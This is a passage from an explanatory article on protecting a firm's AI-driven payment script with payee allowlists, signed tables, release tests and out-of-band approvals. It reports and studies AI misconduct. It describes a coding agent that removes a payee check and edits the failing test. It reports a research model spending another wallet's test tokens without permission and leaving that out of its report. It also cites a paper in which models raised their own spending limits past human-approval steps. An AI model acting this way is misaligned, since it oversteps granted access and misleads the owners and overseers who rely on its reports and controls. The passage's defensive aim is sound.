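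Exchanges also differ in what they do with other payments during the wait. Gemini lets customers keep paying their existing addresses. Bitfinex holds all withdrawals for five days after a customer modifies an existing list. This hold protects the owner better if an intruder has changed several things at once, but a firm that added a plumber on Monday couldn't pay its staff until Saturday. Anyone who can edit the list could also block all the firm's payments by changing it.

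Kraken's *Adding and confirming a new cryptocurrency withdrawal address* explains that the exchange automatically approves an address added from a trusted device. Customers can prevent this with a settings lock, which blocks all new addresses. An owner whose agent works on the bookkeeper's computer should turn on the lock, since Kraken may already trust that computer.

### Who should get the alert

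A delay alone would probably not have saved Baltimore's money. Nearly three weeks passed between the change of account and the second payment, and nobody at the city noticed. The real supplier would have known immediately that the change was false, so the firm should tell the supplier about any change, using the contact details it had before the request. For the hosting company, the bookkeeper could say, "From 14 June we'll pay you into the account ending in 9902. Is that right?"

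While the firm waits for an answer, the script can keep paying the old account. If the change was false, the hosting company gets its money as usual. If the change was genuine and the company has closed its old account, the bank will probably return the payment, and the firm can send it again. With most suppliers, a short delay does much less harm than a payment to a thief.

If a payment to a new payee can't wait, the bookkeeper can still approve it as a one-off. She should expect some urgent requests to be fraudulent, because a thief also has reason to call a payment urgent.

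### Signed tables and releases

Phone calls and second approvers don't help when somebody edits the payee table directly. Cyber Daily reports that the Auditor-General of Victoria, Australia, found four cases in which criminals got into government departments' supplier files and changed bank details.

Digital signatures can keep the script from using a payee table that was changed without approval. After two people approve a change, each uses a private key on their own device to sign a fingerprint of the whole table. The script has the matching public keys and loads the table only if both signatures are valid. If an intruder replaces the hosting company's account, 4471, with 9902, the fingerprint changes and the signatures no longer match, so the script stops paying and alerts the owner.

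An intruder could still restore an old table, whose signatures remain valid. That table might include a supplier the firm dropped after a dispute, or a cap it has since lowered. Each table needs a version number inside the signed data, and the script should refuse any version older than the last one it loaded. The script's public keys also need protection, because anyone who can replace them can make the script accept a table they signed themselves.

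The firm can sign new versions of the script in the same way and set the computer that holds the payment key to run only signed versions. A signed version can still contain mistakes. Bankr's developers dropped their block on Grok when they rewrote their code, and they might well have signed that version. Before each release, a test program should propose a payment to an unlisted payee, a payment one cent over the cap and a duplicate payment. If the script accepts any of them, the firm shouldn't release that version.

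A coding agent could defeat these tests even without an attacker. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug that blocks legitimate invoices. The agent might remove the payee check and then change the test that fails without it. The developer would see a program that pays the invoices and passes its tests. To prevent this, the firm can let the agent edit a copy of the code without giving it access to the release keys or the running script. The people who sign the release should look closely at any change to the tests.

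An administrator with full control of the computer can bypass all of this by replacing the program that verifies the signatures. A second payee list at the bank helps if a different person manages it, since a thief would have to take over both accounts. Some providers also make it harder to weaken the controls. On Coinbase Prime, Coinbase's service for institutions, customers can set how many people must approve an action, and Coinbase may require a video call if their settings fall below its recommended security levels.

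### Keys the script doesn't hold

Anyone who has the signing key can pay without the script, so the firm should treat a new key like a new payee, with two people to approve it, a wait before it can sign payments and an alert to the owner. The separate program that checks the bank's records for extra payments can also reveal a stolen key, because a payment made without the script has no matching proposal.

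Replacing the system that holds the keys can require rebuilding the payee list. Gemini warns customers that approved addresses don't carry over when they upgrade to its new custody system, so they must authorize each address again. A firm with thirty suppliers would have to approve thirty entries, probably in a hurry, and could easily miss a wrong account. A short program can compare the new list with the old one and show the approvers only the differences.

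Even if the firm protects its own keys, an agent may find and use somebody else's. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model had to get the code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum that charges fees in test tokens (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet" (its report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*) and did not permit the model to spend from an account it found by itself. After failing to get free tokens, the model paid the fees from another account's test wallet.

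The tokens had little real value. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission to spend them, then decided that their lack of value made the spending acceptable. It left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs. OpenAI warned that a model may decide for itself that spending someone else's funds is harmless and go ahead without asking the owner. This is OpenAI's account of a single research run, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents would do the same.

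A payment script can limit only payments made with the keys it holds. In OpenAI's case, the model paid with a key from elsewhere, so a script would have had no proposal to check. The usual formula for the largest loss wouldn't have applied either, because it counts only the money in the owner's account, and this money belonged to somebody else.

The owner therefore has to limit the agent's other tools as well. An agent that only reads invoices and proposes payments doesn't need open internet access. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI responded to the incident by adding safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases. It also expanded its monitoring to alert security staff if a model goes online without permission.

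### Approval on a device the agent can't reach

An agent may also be able to complete an approval step meant for a person. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, reports that nine of the ten models tested raised their own spending limit in at least one run, despite a step that required human approval. The paper concludes that approval has to go through something the agent can't access or imitate. The service that receives the approval must also be able to verify where it came from.

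An owner can start by listing everything the agent can read, change or operate. If a person could approve a new payee using only the items on that list, the agent probably could too. If those items are also enough to pass the authentication that the EU requires for changes to a list of trusted beneficiaries, the agent could probably pass it. Approving payees on a separate phone is better, as long as no agent runs on it and the approval app shows the full account number.

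Even a secure phone can prove only that somebody approved the change. Breckenridge and colleagues leave open whether that person was attentive. People are more likely to be attentive if the firm asks for their approval less often, which is easier to do for changes to the payee list than for payments.

### People change the list and the script pays

Checking changes to the payee list carefully takes time, but most firms add suppliers much less often than they pay them. The firm that makes 1,000 payments a month pays 40 new payees, and if ten existing suppliers also change their accounts, it has 50 changes to check. If the phone call and second approval together take 15 minutes per change, that is 12.5 hours a month, compared with 33.3 hours for spending two minutes on every payment.

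Coinbase Prime comes close to this design. A customer's software can submit a new address to the address book, but people have to approve it in a separate interface. By default, people also approve each withdrawal, although customers can relax that requirement for automated payments. Customers can turn off the address book, so an owner who wants a fixed list has to make sure the agent can't change that setting.

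For the plumber's $640 invoice, the combined design could work as follows.

1. The agent finds no label for the plumber and submits a request for a new payee. The request has no effect on the payee table.
2. The bookkeeper phones the plumber at the number she used to book the repair. She enters the account number he gives her, 7315, without copying anything from the invoice or the agent's request.
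3. The owner sees the name, full account number, cap and memo on a separate phone. After asking how the bookkeeper confirmed the account, the owner approves the entry, and both of them sign the new table.
4. The firm tells the plumber about the new entry and waits several days. Either the owner or the bookkeeper can cancel it during that time.
5. The script loads the new table. The agent can now propose payments to `plumber`, and the script makes them within the cap without asking anyone.

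If a thief had sent the agent a copy of the invoice with account 9902, the false number would have stopped at the second step.

One person should be able to remove a payee or lower a cap immediately, since a mistake would usually only delay a payment. Adding the payee back should count as a new entry. Two people should also approve any change that could increase losses, such as a higher cap, a shorter wait or a different address for alerts.

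The script's limits still help if a thief gets past both approvers. Baltimore lost control of $1.5 million in two payments. If a thief replaced the hosting company's account, the script would send at most two payments of $1,500 in 30 days, and the real company would probably soon ask about its unpaid bill. The firm can reduce that loss further by capping the first payment to any new or changed account at, say, $100 and holding the rest until the supplier confirms by phone that the money has arrived.
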